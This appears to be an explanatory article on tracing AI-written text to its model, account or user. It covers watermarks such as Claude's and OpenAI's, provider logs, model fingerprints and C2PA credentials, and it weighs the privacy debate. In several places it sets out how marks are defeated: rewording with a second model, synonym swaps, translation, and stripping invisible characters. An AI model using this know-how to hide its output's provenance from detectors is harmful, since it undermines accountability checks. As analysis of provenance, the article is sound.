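# How AI-generated text can identify its users and models

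## How a text can point back to its source

Attribution means assigning a text to a source. When a language model wrote the text, the source may be the model, the account that requested the text, the conversation containing the request, or a person. Some of the evidence is in the text, and the rest is in the records of the provider, the company that runs the model for users (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google).

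### One passage, several questions

Suppose an anonymous 300-word post on a town forum accuses a dental clinic of reusing needles. The clinic's lawyer suspects a chatbot wrote it, but has only the text as evidence. The lawyer could ask which provider's model produced the post, which version of the model it was, which account sent the request, which conversation the post came from, and who was at the keyboard. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the next.

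Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked five current models which model had written a given text, without web access or a list of candidates. Three of the five named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They almost never named the right version. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model and the most accurate of the five, did so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The models usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

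The developer and the provider can also be different companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open models that other companies developed. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model privately, and then there is no provider to ask.

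Identifying an account may not identify a person. The account may belong to a business whose app passes on requests from thousands of customers, a family may share it, or a thief may have taken it over. The person who asked for the text may also be different from the person who posted it. If the lawyer could find the conversation, that would establish both the provider and the account, but not the person.

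Sometimes the person behind a text is easy to identify. Desai and colleagues also ran their test on about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose authorship had never been public. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them without using any information about a provider, account or conversation.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and starts the next step. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, stress that the model and the preceding text determine the probabilities, while the token is random.

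The randomness normally comes from a procedure that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. If the probabilities stay the same, reusing the seed reproduces the text, and changing the seed usually changes the text.

How much the draw matters varies from word to word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) has a good pair of examples. After "The weather today was cold and…", the words "overcast" and "grey" would both do. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" is right. Entropy puts a number on the difference. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

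H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In an invented example, a model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 0.4 each and "windy" the remaining 0.2. The entropy is then about 1.5 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. If, for example, "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has 0.01, the word is almost certain and the entropy is only about 0.08 bits.

Attribution depends heavily on entropy, which measures how much choice the model has in wording the text. When many wordings are possible, there is room for a hidden pattern and for the model's own habits. An exact repeat is also unlikely. If each of 100 tokens offers one bit of choice, a typical wording has roughly one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of coming up again from the same prompt. A list of American presidents in order has almost no entropy, so it would look the same from any competent source.

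### Four kinds of evidence

The first kind is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the provider plants in a text by letting a secret number, the key, control the random draw of words. A detector that holds the key can test a text for the pattern. Because the pattern is in the words, it survives copy and paste. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that it may persist through some editing, though not reliably in a very short or heavily rewritten passage. A provider can let outsiders run the test without giving them the key, and Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, news media and fact-checkers, among others. In the clinic's case, a positive result would point only to Claude, since Anthropic states that nothing in the mark or the key leads to a user, an organisation or a chat. Claude's watermark is zero-bit, which means it signals only its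 own presence. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, which could be an account number.

The provider's log is a stored record of prompts, outputs, accounts and times, separate from the text itself. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists names, contact and payment details, prompts, internet addresses and the date and time of requests among the data it collects. Only the provider can search such a log, so the lawyer who has the post can't check it, and the provider has no reason to look for the post. Chocron and colleagues regard this split as the central obstacle to tracing AI agents. Copying and pasting the text doesn't affect the log, but a search works only if the wording still resembles the stored output and the record exists. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless security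 or legal obligations require it to keep the chat longer. OpenAI also offers business customers a "Zero Data Retention" option, so for some texts there may be no log to search.

Song and Shahabi imagine a perfect version of this record, a permanent "ledger" of every prompt and response, in order. Given the ledger and an explicit rule for what counts as a match, there is a definite yes-or-no answer at any moment to whether a string came from a provider's model. They propose judging a watermark by how faithfully its detector reproduces that answer. They concede that direct access to such a ledger is unrealistic, and a watermark serves as a substitute for it.

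A model fingerprint is a set of unplanned regularities in a model's outputs, such as favoured words or frequent lists, that sets it apart from other models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes fingerprints from watermarks by how they are checked. Testing for a watermark takes a key, whereas a fingerprint is checked by comparing the text with samples from candidate models, which an outsider can do without the provider's help. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers from eight models of different families. It picked the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The fingerprint mostly survives pasting into a plain-text box, which strips headings and bold type but keeps the vocabulary. Accuracy was still 72% with the formatting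 and the opening and closing words of each answer removed. A fingerprint cannot identify a user's account, because everyone who uses the model gets text with the same regularities.

The last kind consists of clues to the prompt or to the person behind it. The forum post might mention a Tuesday appointment and the name of a hygienist, or repeat an odd phrase the user typed into the chatbot. Anyone who reads the post, including the provider, can see these clues, and they survive copying because they are part of what the post says. How much they reveal is less certain. Desai and colleagues found that having a model paraphrase a person's writing gave only partial protection, since clues in the content remained. But the same models did poorly at naming a person behind text that a detector had labelled AI-generated, so their success with peer reviews, which people had written themselves, should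 not be assumed to extend to chatbot prose.

### Content credentials

Providers also label files with content credentials, which are signed notes in a file's metadata that record where the file came from. Claude attaches them to image files, for example. They follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and camera makers and photo-editing software use it too. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a free tool that reads these credentials but does not check text. Credentials are easily confused with watermarks, but they are stored beside the content, so a screenshot or a change of format can strip them. Copying a paragraph out of a document normally leaves the credential behind.

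The one exception is a scheme, now included in the C2PA standard, for hiding the note inside plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which are meant to select between alternative forms of a visible character. The scheme uses each of them to stand for one byte of metadata, and the resulting invisible string stays with the text when it is copied and pasted. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they accept that the design is unlikely to disturb searching or the display of text. Unlike a watermark, the whole note can also be removed without changing any words, by a program that deletes invisible characters.

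### Whether a machine wrote it at all

A teacher with a suspicious essay usually wants to know only whether a person or a machine wrote it. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) treats this as a simpler task than naming the source model, because it has two possible answers rather than many. Song and Shahabi make the same point about providers, who must distinguish their own model's text from both human writing and the output of every other model.

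The two questions can have different answers. Commercial detectors such as Pangram look for phrasing typical of AI, so they can flag the clinic post as machine-written without identifying whose model wrote it. Finding no Claude watermark does not show that a human wrote the post. It may also be a mixture, since a patient may have written a truthful complaint and asked a chatbot to tidy it up. Desai and colleagues score the ideas in a text separately from its prose because either can come from a person or a model. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

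Tests for either question can miss texts they should flag and flag texts they shouldn't. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of texts with the source or mark in question that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without it that the test flags. Both rates are needed, because a test that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. In Desai and colleagues' human-or-machine test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

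If GPT wrote the clinic post, a test that labels it "Claude" has produced a false positive, even though the label "AI" would be correct. A test that rarely flags human writing may therefore still often name the wrong provider.

### Older precedents

Scholars counted words to identify authors long before language models existed. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of the Federalist Papers, the essays of 1787–88 in defence of the proposed American constitution. Historians disputed whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace compared how often each man used ordinary words such as "upon", and concluded in favour of Madison. Their task was much easier than that of a lawyer trying to identify who wrote one anonymous post, because they had only two candidates and plenty of known writing by both.

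Colour printers are the precedent for a planted mark. In the mid-1980s Xerox and Canon developed a code of tiny yellow dots, which many colour laser printers and copiers have since put on every page. The public learned of it only in 2004. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, then collected sample printouts and decoded the pattern. Its *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the dots from at least one line of printers gave the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service admitted that the tracking was part of a deal with selected manufacturers, ostensibly to catch counterfeiters. A serial number identifies a machine, much as an account number identifies an account, but an investigator would still have to find out who had used it.

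## Four views on how far AI text should be traceable

In the clinic case, the lawyer wants to trace the post to someone. The writer doesn't want to be identified, and many people would take the writer's side if the complaint about the needles is true. Some researchers want AI text to be traceable to a user's account. The large providers mark text to identify the model but not the user. A third group regards any mark that can link one text to another as a monitoring tool and wants it regulated as one. A fourth doubts that marks are reliable enough to hold anyone responsible. These views overlap. OpenAI, for example, marks some of its text and is also unusually cautious about what a mark proves.

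### Tracing a text to an account

Detecting AI text often does nothing to stop the person misusing it. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) use this point to argue for account-level tracing in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*. They imagine a bot that runs on ChatGPT and carries out romance scams, tricking people into transferring large sums. Even if every message has a watermark, the victims won't check for it. A messaging platform might check and ban the bot, but the scammer can move to another platform. Once the fraud is discovered, the police, the platform and OpenAI may all have the messages, but they can learn from the watermark only that ChatGPT wrote the text, which isn't enough to arrest the scammer or protect the next victim.

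If the mark led to the scammer's account, or to the API token the bot uses, OpenAI could cut off access and someone could take legal action. Unlike banning the bot, cutting off access removes the tool that writes the messages. This is an advantage only if the scammer finds the model harder to replace than the messaging platform.

Cohen and colleagues do not want every check to identify a user. They mention spam filtering as a use that may not need tracing, since a message can be discarded without identifying its sender. Their scheme can therefore detect the mark in a short passage, but it needs a longer one to trace the text to a user.

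In another example from Cohen and colleagues, three people use ChatGPT to write a shoddy legal brief together, each borrowing from different outputs and adding their own text. The scheme should identify at least one of the three without implicating any innocent user. This guarantee is mathematical and holds only when enough of the model's wording survives in the finished brief. Cohen and colleagues accept that other researchers have proved strong limits on what any watermark can do against a motivated opponent with resources, but they argue that even a little extra work can make a bad actor's job much harder.

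An account-level mark would help the clinic. The lawyer could ask the provider to use the mark in the post to identify the account, and then seek the account holder's name. But a hygienist who had seen the needles reused and asked a chatbot to help word the post would be just as easy to find.

### Marking the model and leaving out the user

Anthropic designed its watermark only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote at least part of a text. The company adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026. Identifying the user is not part of that purpose.

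Readers can have a good reason to ask whether a machine was involved in writing a text without having any claim to know who used it. Aadit Sheth, who co-founded a communications company for executives, defended the Claude watermark on similar grounds. He thinks audiences should be able to tell whether the words they read reflect a person's own thinking, according to ifeng Tech's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. Other supporters hope that marks will help developers keep AI text out of the training data for new models, since repeated training on such text may make models worse. Including an account number in the mark would not help with either aim.

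OpenAI has made the same choice. Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company's text detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and does not identify the user or reveal prompts and conversations. Claude's mark is based on SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published and Google has applied to Gemini's output since 2024.

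Keeping the user's identity out of a watermark matters more when nobody can avoid the watermark. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to confine the watermark to one region. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that users cannot turn it off. If such a watermark also identified accounts, any text from Claude that a user published under a pseudonym would contain a hidden account identifier.

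Anthropic also says that the mark has no bearing on who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it, and that it does not change a user's rights under the company's terms.

One drawback is that the romance scammer's messages can be traced only to a company. The choice also doesn't make users anonymous to that company, which may still have their accounts and chats in its log.

### Treating marks as monitoring tools

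*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) starts from the point that a zero-bit watermark, which carries no message, can still identify an account if the provider gives each account its own key. ("Primitive" here means a basic building block.) Anyone who has all the keys can try each one on an anonymous text, and the key that fits best belongs to the account that produced it. In small tests with up to 16 accounts, this worked for nearly every output. The tests included SynthID-Text, so the privacy of a mark like Claude's depends on how the provider assigns keys as well as on the method.

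Aremu and colleagues worry most about repeated attribution. In one of their scenarios, a provider gives an authority access to the detector and a list matching keys to accounts for a single investigation. If the access continues afterwards and the keys stay the same, the authority can attribute any text it finds from those accounts, including text published outside the provider's service. Someone without the keys might also be able to attribute anonymous texts to an account by studying texts published under a known name and learning to recognise that account's mark. The tests showed that this was possible for one text method, given many labelled examples.

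One objection is that providers already log every request, so a watermark gives them no new power. Aremu and colleagues reply that a log stays with the provider and covers only requests to its own service, while a watermark stays in the text wherever it goes. Anyone with the detector and the list of keys could attribute a forum post without looking inside an account. Another objection is that attribution is the whole purpose of watermarking, and that restricting it would weaken accountability. Aremu and colleagues agree that a single authorised attribution for a stated purpose is a proper use, but they want to limit the reuse of the same access to follow an account from one setting to another.

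They would regulate how many accounts share a key, how long a key stays in use, and who can use the detector and the list of keys. Each involves a compromise. If a thousand accounts share a key, a match identifies only the group, which protects its members but makes it harder for an investigator to find the author. Changing keys regularly makes it harder to connect old texts with new ones, unless the observer can see which new key replaced which old one. Restricting access does not protect users from the people who still have it. Their rules would also set out who can authorise repeated attribution, how long results may be kept and how a user can contest them.

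This argument concerns what a watermark makes possible. Aremu and colleagues report no actual surveillance, and they say their experiments do not show that monitoring would work across a whole population of users.

Civil-liberties arguments for anonymous speech also weigh against traceability, and they are much older than language models. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court reasoned that anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions from retaliation. In 2005, Electronic Frontier Foundation lawyer Lee Tien similarly warned that the yellow printer dots made it easier for governments to find dissenters, and gave the example of samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet Union.

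For AI text, this argument is strongest against account-level marks. A government would learn very little about a pamphleteer from a shared mark that shows only "Claude". However, anonymous writers have to decide whether to publish before they know who will get access to a detector. Some will not publish a text if they suspect it could be traced to them, even if they are wrong.

### Doubting that marks can support an accusation

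OpenAI had a working text watermark for about two years before August 2024 and did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported on the internal debate that month, and *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes two surveys from the company's documents. In April 2023, a survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In OpenAI's survey of its own users the same month, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

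The surveys contradict each other less than they appear to, because the public was considering a tool that would check other people's writing, while the users were considering one that would check their own. The 69% figure measures expectations, not how often false accusations would happen.

OpenAI gave its own reasons in a statement that August. It said the method was highly accurate and still worked after local changes to the text, but that bad actors could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried about stigma for people who rely on AI as a writing aid, particularly non-native English speakers. OpenAI had shelved a classifier for AI text in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

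Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, added a commercial argument. A provider that marks its text loses customers and catches few cheats, because a determined cheat will choose another capable model that leaves no mark. He thought marking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind. The commercial part of this argument is weaker now that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. But a cheat can still run an open model without a watermark.

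OpenAI still had many of its reservations when it introduced a text watermark, called textGrain, in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, though business customers elsewhere can choose to use it. Rijo reports that only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and that OpenAI kept it off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone.

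The test results help to explain the caution. With the detector set to a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. Replacing words with synonyms reduced detection much more. In one test on 400-token texts, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words were replaced, and to 17% when a quarter were.

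The 1% rate is also a problem, because a school that checked 1,000 unmarked essays should expect about ten false alarms. In Fan Xiaoli's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), an interview for the newspaper China Science Daily, Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, sensibly treats a watermark as a lead for checking where a text came from. Li says it cannot settle how much of the text a person wrote and how much a model did.

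A correct match can also mislead readers about where the content came from. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If the clinic's accuser wrote an honest complaint in Polish and asked Claude to translate it into English, the detector could correctly identify Claude's text, and a careless reader could still conclude that AI had invented the story.

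The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates for its mark. Without those rates, a teacher or an editor cannot judge how much weight to give the mark. The Next Web also complained that it "catches the honest and misses the deliberate", since anyone trying to hide their use of a model can ask a second one to rewrite the text. This is a serious problem for accountability, because the people most likely to face questions are those who saw no reason to conceal anything.

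### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its watermark in a help-centre article on Monday 10 August 2026, and the press reported it the next day (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images*, 2026). The help-centre article gave little detail about how the mark worked. The headline of Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) added that the mark would "follow you around". On Friday Anthropic published answers to questions it had received, including an assurance that the mark does not identify users.

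By then, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark. The users Business Insider interviewed feared that clients or institutions would find out they had used AI at all, a more practical worry than a hidden account number. ifeng Tech describes several of them. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried that the mark would remain in original work that Claude had only translated, spell-checked or lightly summarised, and could cause trouble where academic or professional rules restrict AI. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, feared that marked code could raise questions about who had written it or trigger penalty clauses in contracts. The watermark also prompted him to look at Chinese AI services.

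Anthropic's assurance that the mark doesn't identify any person is little help to Rajtmajer, because his client already knows who delivered the code. When a text's author is known, a mark that identifies only Claude is enough to reveal that the author used AI.

Villarroya was right about translation, but the fears about proofreading and code were less well founded. Anthropic explains that if a user asks only for corrections to grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. Code usually contains less of the mark than prose because so much of it has to be exact.

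In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a tool should never give up any precision to hide clues in a text. He describes a design in which the model favours words on a secret "green" list over those on a "red" one. Anthropic says that in its own design, the key only settles choices that would otherwise be left to chance. Part of Gruber's complaint therefore applies to sampling in general, since a model that draws its words at random doesn't choose the single best word each time, even without a watermark. His point about candour is stronger, because Anthropic's first article promised an "imperceptible" mark under a title about how Claude marks content, but did not explain how. Gruber guessed that the method used hidden characters, and other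 readers could just as easily have guessed that it hid names in the text.

*LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon* (Bergmann, 2026), an article published by IBM, rejects the mistaken claim by the chief executive of Writer, an AI company, that the watermark in effect treated Claude's output as Anthropic's property. It also argues that the wider alarm is misguided. Some users had compared the watermark to a scarlet letter, the badge of shame in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel. Bergmann answers that nobody can see the mark without a special detector, which gives only a probability. He adds that Google had used the same technology on Gemini since 2024 with almost no controversy, though this may mean only that few Gemini users knew. IBM also signed the EU code, so it has an interest in calming the alarm.

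Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no upward trend in cancellations. A few dozen posts are poor evidence of what most users thought, but they show which worries occurred to people first.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a scam victim's interests against an anonymous writer's, and much of the rest is about facts.

Whether text should be traceable to an account depends partly on whether ordinary text can identify the account reliably. The clinic post has 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, which is about the length at which OpenAI's detector does well with unedited prose, but that detector only gives a yes or no. Picking out one account is much harder. Cohen and colleagues cite more than 180 million monthly users for ChatGPT. If each user had a separate key and OpenAI tested a post against all of them at a false-positive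 rate of 1% per key, it should expect about 1.8 million false matches. An account-level mark therefore needs a far stricter test, which requires more text or a stronger signal. If the text is usually too short or too heavily edited for that, account-level tracing will fail in practice, however good the case for it is.

Outsiders cannot check providers' assurances about what a mark carries. Someone who submits a passage and gets back "watermark found" cannot tell whether all users share one key or each has their own, because the result would be the same either way. Aremu and colleagues want providers to disclose how they assign keys, how long the keys last and who has access to them. Disclosure would help, but unless an independent auditor can inspect the system, users have to trust what the provider discloses and cannot test its claim that the mark contains nothing about them.

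Chat logs may make account-level marks unnecessary. In the romance scam, the police have the messages and OpenAI may have the chats that produced them, so a search of the logs could lead to the account without any watermark. A mark would be most useful where the log no longer exists, or where the text has been edited enough that the search fails but the mark can still be read. Even then, the provider would need a list that connects the account number in the mark to a customer, and keeping that list creates some of the same privacy risks as keeping a log.

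Finally, tracing may not reach the people who do the most harm. A scammer can sign up with stolen details, put the text through a second model, or run an open model privately. Tracing works best on people who take none of these precautions. They include the patient with a grievance and the student who used Claude to fix an essay, but also careless criminals. The case for account-level tracing depends a good deal on how many careless criminals there are.

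## Finding the conversation that produced a passage

If a provider agrees to help the clinic's lawyer, the most direct way to find the account is to search the provider's log for the post. This works without a watermark because a model that draws its words at random almost never writes the same long passage twice.

### Why a long passage is nearly unique

Suppose a provider runs a model twice on the same prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model answers with exactly the text y. Both runs produce y with probability p(y)², so the chance that the two runs coincide is the sum over all possible texts:

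P(same text twice) = Σ p(y)²

The sum is large only if a few texts have most of the probability. It would be 1 for a model that always gave the same answer, and one millionth for a model with a million equally likely answers.

The formula also works for a single token. In the weather example, "overcast" and "grey" had a probability of 0.4 each and "windy" had 0.2, so two runs pick the same word with probability 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. The collision entropy is −log₂ of that probability, or about 1.5 bits. It is never higher than ordinary entropy, and for a lopsided choice it is much lower. The "Mathematica" example has 0.08 bits of ordinary entropy but only 0.03 bits of collision entropy. Using ordinary entropy in this calculation therefore underestimates how often text repeats.

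As an illustration, if every token contributed 0.5 bits of collision entropy regardless of the preceding text, two runs would agree on each token with probability 2^-0.5, or about 71%. These probabilities multiply, so the runs would agree on a 100-token passage with probability 2^-50, or about one in a quadrillion, and on a 20-token passage with probability 2^-10, or about 1 in 1,000. If the provider ran the prompt another billion times, it should expect practically no repeats of the 100-token passage and about a million of the 20-token one.

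A billion runs contain so many pairs that, by the same arithmetic, about 440 pairs would match on all 100 tokens. That doesn't matter to the lawyer, who starts with one particular passage.

Half a bit per token is plausible, but not cautious. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the entropy of Llama models as a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. Half a bit corresponds to a branching factor of 1.4. They found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant usually divided the branching factor by two to five, and in an extreme case cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The branching factor also tended to fall as the text went on.

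A branching factor of 1.2 is only 0.26 bits per token. Even if all of that counted as collision entropy, a billion runs would reproduce a 100-token passage about a dozen times. A 200-token passage would again be practically unique, and the clinic post has about 400 tokens. A billion runs of one prompt is also close to the worst case, because hardly any prompt is run that often and different prompts usually produce different words.

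### Where the wording repeats

Short answers often repeat. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) draws on a census of 105 models' answers to 96 questions that call for one word, such as "Name a color", and the models largely gave the same answers. Refusals often consist of stock sentences. Code leaves little choice of wording, so many programmers who ask for the same short function may get identical text.

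Repeats also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so two runs on the same prompt will almost certainly produce the same text. A passage can then be distinctive only if its prompt is. Everyone who types "write a complaint about a dentist" may get the same passage, but a patient who includes the hygienist's name and the details of a Tuesday appointment will probably still get one that nobody else gets.

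Answers can be alike even when the prompt is open-ended and the temperature is high. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. It then compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

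Different models also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave identical mottos for a self-help page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the similarity scores and found that 20–32% of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even when they expressed different ideas. Part of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But the researchers accept that some of the effect remains. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

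The similarity scores measure closeness of meaning rather than repeated wording, and two river metaphors can still be worded differently. Similar AI answers are therefore a bigger problem when searching by meaning than when searching for exact words. They interfere with an exact search mainly when the passage is as short as a motto or an advertising line.

### Searching for the exact words

A simple exact search could work like this:

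1. Clean up the post by removing its formatting and standardising capitals, spaces and quotation marks, which often change when people paste text.
2. Cut it into overlapping runs of, say, eight words.
3. Look up each run in an index that lists the stored outputs containing it.
4. Take the outputs that share the most runs with the post and compare each one with it in full.
5. For the best match, read the account, the conversation and the time from the log.

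Overlapping runs can still match a post to the output it came from after some editing. A 300-word post contains 293 runs of eight words, and changing one word alters at most eight of them. Ten scattered changes would leave at least 213 runs intact, far more than an unrelated text would share. Stock phrases can give many outputs a run or two in common with the post, and the full comparison in the fourth step guards against these false matches.

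The post may also be in the log for innocent reasons. For example, a reader might have pasted it into a chatbot to ask whether it was libellous. The provider should therefore search outputs separately from prompts and rule out any record made after the post appeared. Even an earlier output may repeat words the user supplied, such as when the user asked the model to correct the spelling.

Prompts can also be used to search for a conversation. In a 2025 warrant, US investigators asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts they already knew.

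Searching a provider's logs takes much less work when the search covers only a narrow period. Chocron and colleagues use this in their method for tracing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on someone's behalf. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, in a message or web page that the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it. The provider then looks for the string in the prompts it received around that time, so the work depends on how many sessions were active then, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues also made the search about twice as fast by comparing stored tokens instead of characters. In their tests, the method found the right session almost every time when the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide.

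This approach needs an agent that is still running, so it can't help with a post that is already on a forum. The clinic's lawyer knows only when the post appeared, and the user may have generated it days or weeks earlier.

### Searching by meaning

An exact search fails if someone has reworded the whole text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers search their stored outputs by meaning instead. The provider converts every output into an embedding when the model produces it, and adds the embedding to a database. When someone submits a suspicious passage, the provider converts that passage in the same way and measures its similarity to every entry. If q is the embedding of the passage and yᵢ is the embedding of the i-th stored output, the score is

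score = maxᵢ (q · yᵢ) / (|q| |yᵢ|)

An unchanged output scores 1, and rewording lowers the score. The provider reports a match if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the provider can detect text that has been reworded more heavily, but it also wrongly flags more human writing.

Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, an older search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. In one test, BM25 found 95.2% of reworded outputs from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, while embeddings found 75.4%. Rewording tends to leave names and other specific details unchanged, which probably helped BM25. In the clinic's case, the hygienist's name would be a better clue than the general theme of dirty needles.

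The largest tests used databases of 15 million outputs, with the threshold set so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written passages. The search found 97.3% of reworded passages in the style of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With a million outputs in the database, it found 98.3% and 90.0%. It found fewer than a quarter of the reworded passages when queries were 20 words long, but this share rose rapidly as queries lengthened to about 50 words.

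These results were impressive in 2023, because other detectors did badly on the same reworded text. But they don't show that a search by meaning can reliably identify an account. A search counted as successful if its best score cleared the threshold, which shows that the database contains something similar but not that the best match is the source. If thousands of people have asked a model for complaints about dentists, many of the outputs will be similar, and a reworded post may be closest to the wrong one. A popular provider would also fill a database of 15 million outputs within days. Krishna and colleagues note that false positives increase with the size of the database, so a much larger one would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more reworded text.

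A 2023 paper treated privacy as a bigger obstacle than storage or search time. It estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take about five terabytes a month, and that a search at that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop. But even a tool that answers only yes or no lets outsiders test guesses about what other people's chats contain.

One version of Chocron and colleagues' 2026 method searches by meaning. The investigator works several ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, a topic and a habit of speech, into what the agent reads, rather than a string. The provider uses a classifier to score each session from the relevant period for those features, and returns a ranked list of sessions that contain enough of them. Many callers are angry, but few sessions in the same few minutes will share a secret combination of, say, five features. Planting this distinctive content in advance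 solves the problem of similar outputs, but isn't possible for text that already exists.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes another design, which addresses the privacy problem by storing conversations in a sealed part of the computer that the provider can't read. In one test, a user complained that a confidential reference number had turned up in a request to an unfamiliar address. The provider asked for an investigation, and a language model read the saved conversation inside the sealed area and answered without showing the provider the messages. The model had instructions to read only that user's conversations, so the design can explain what happened in a known account but can't find an unknown one.

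### Re-running the model from its seed

Even if a search finds a likely conversation and the provider has recorded the random seed, running the model again with the same prompt and seed often doesn't reproduce the passage, though in theory it should.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a server adds its numbers depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling, so the token probabilities shift slightly from run to run. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

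Parikh cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3 235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different texts, even though the temperature was set to zero, which removes randomness from the choice of words.

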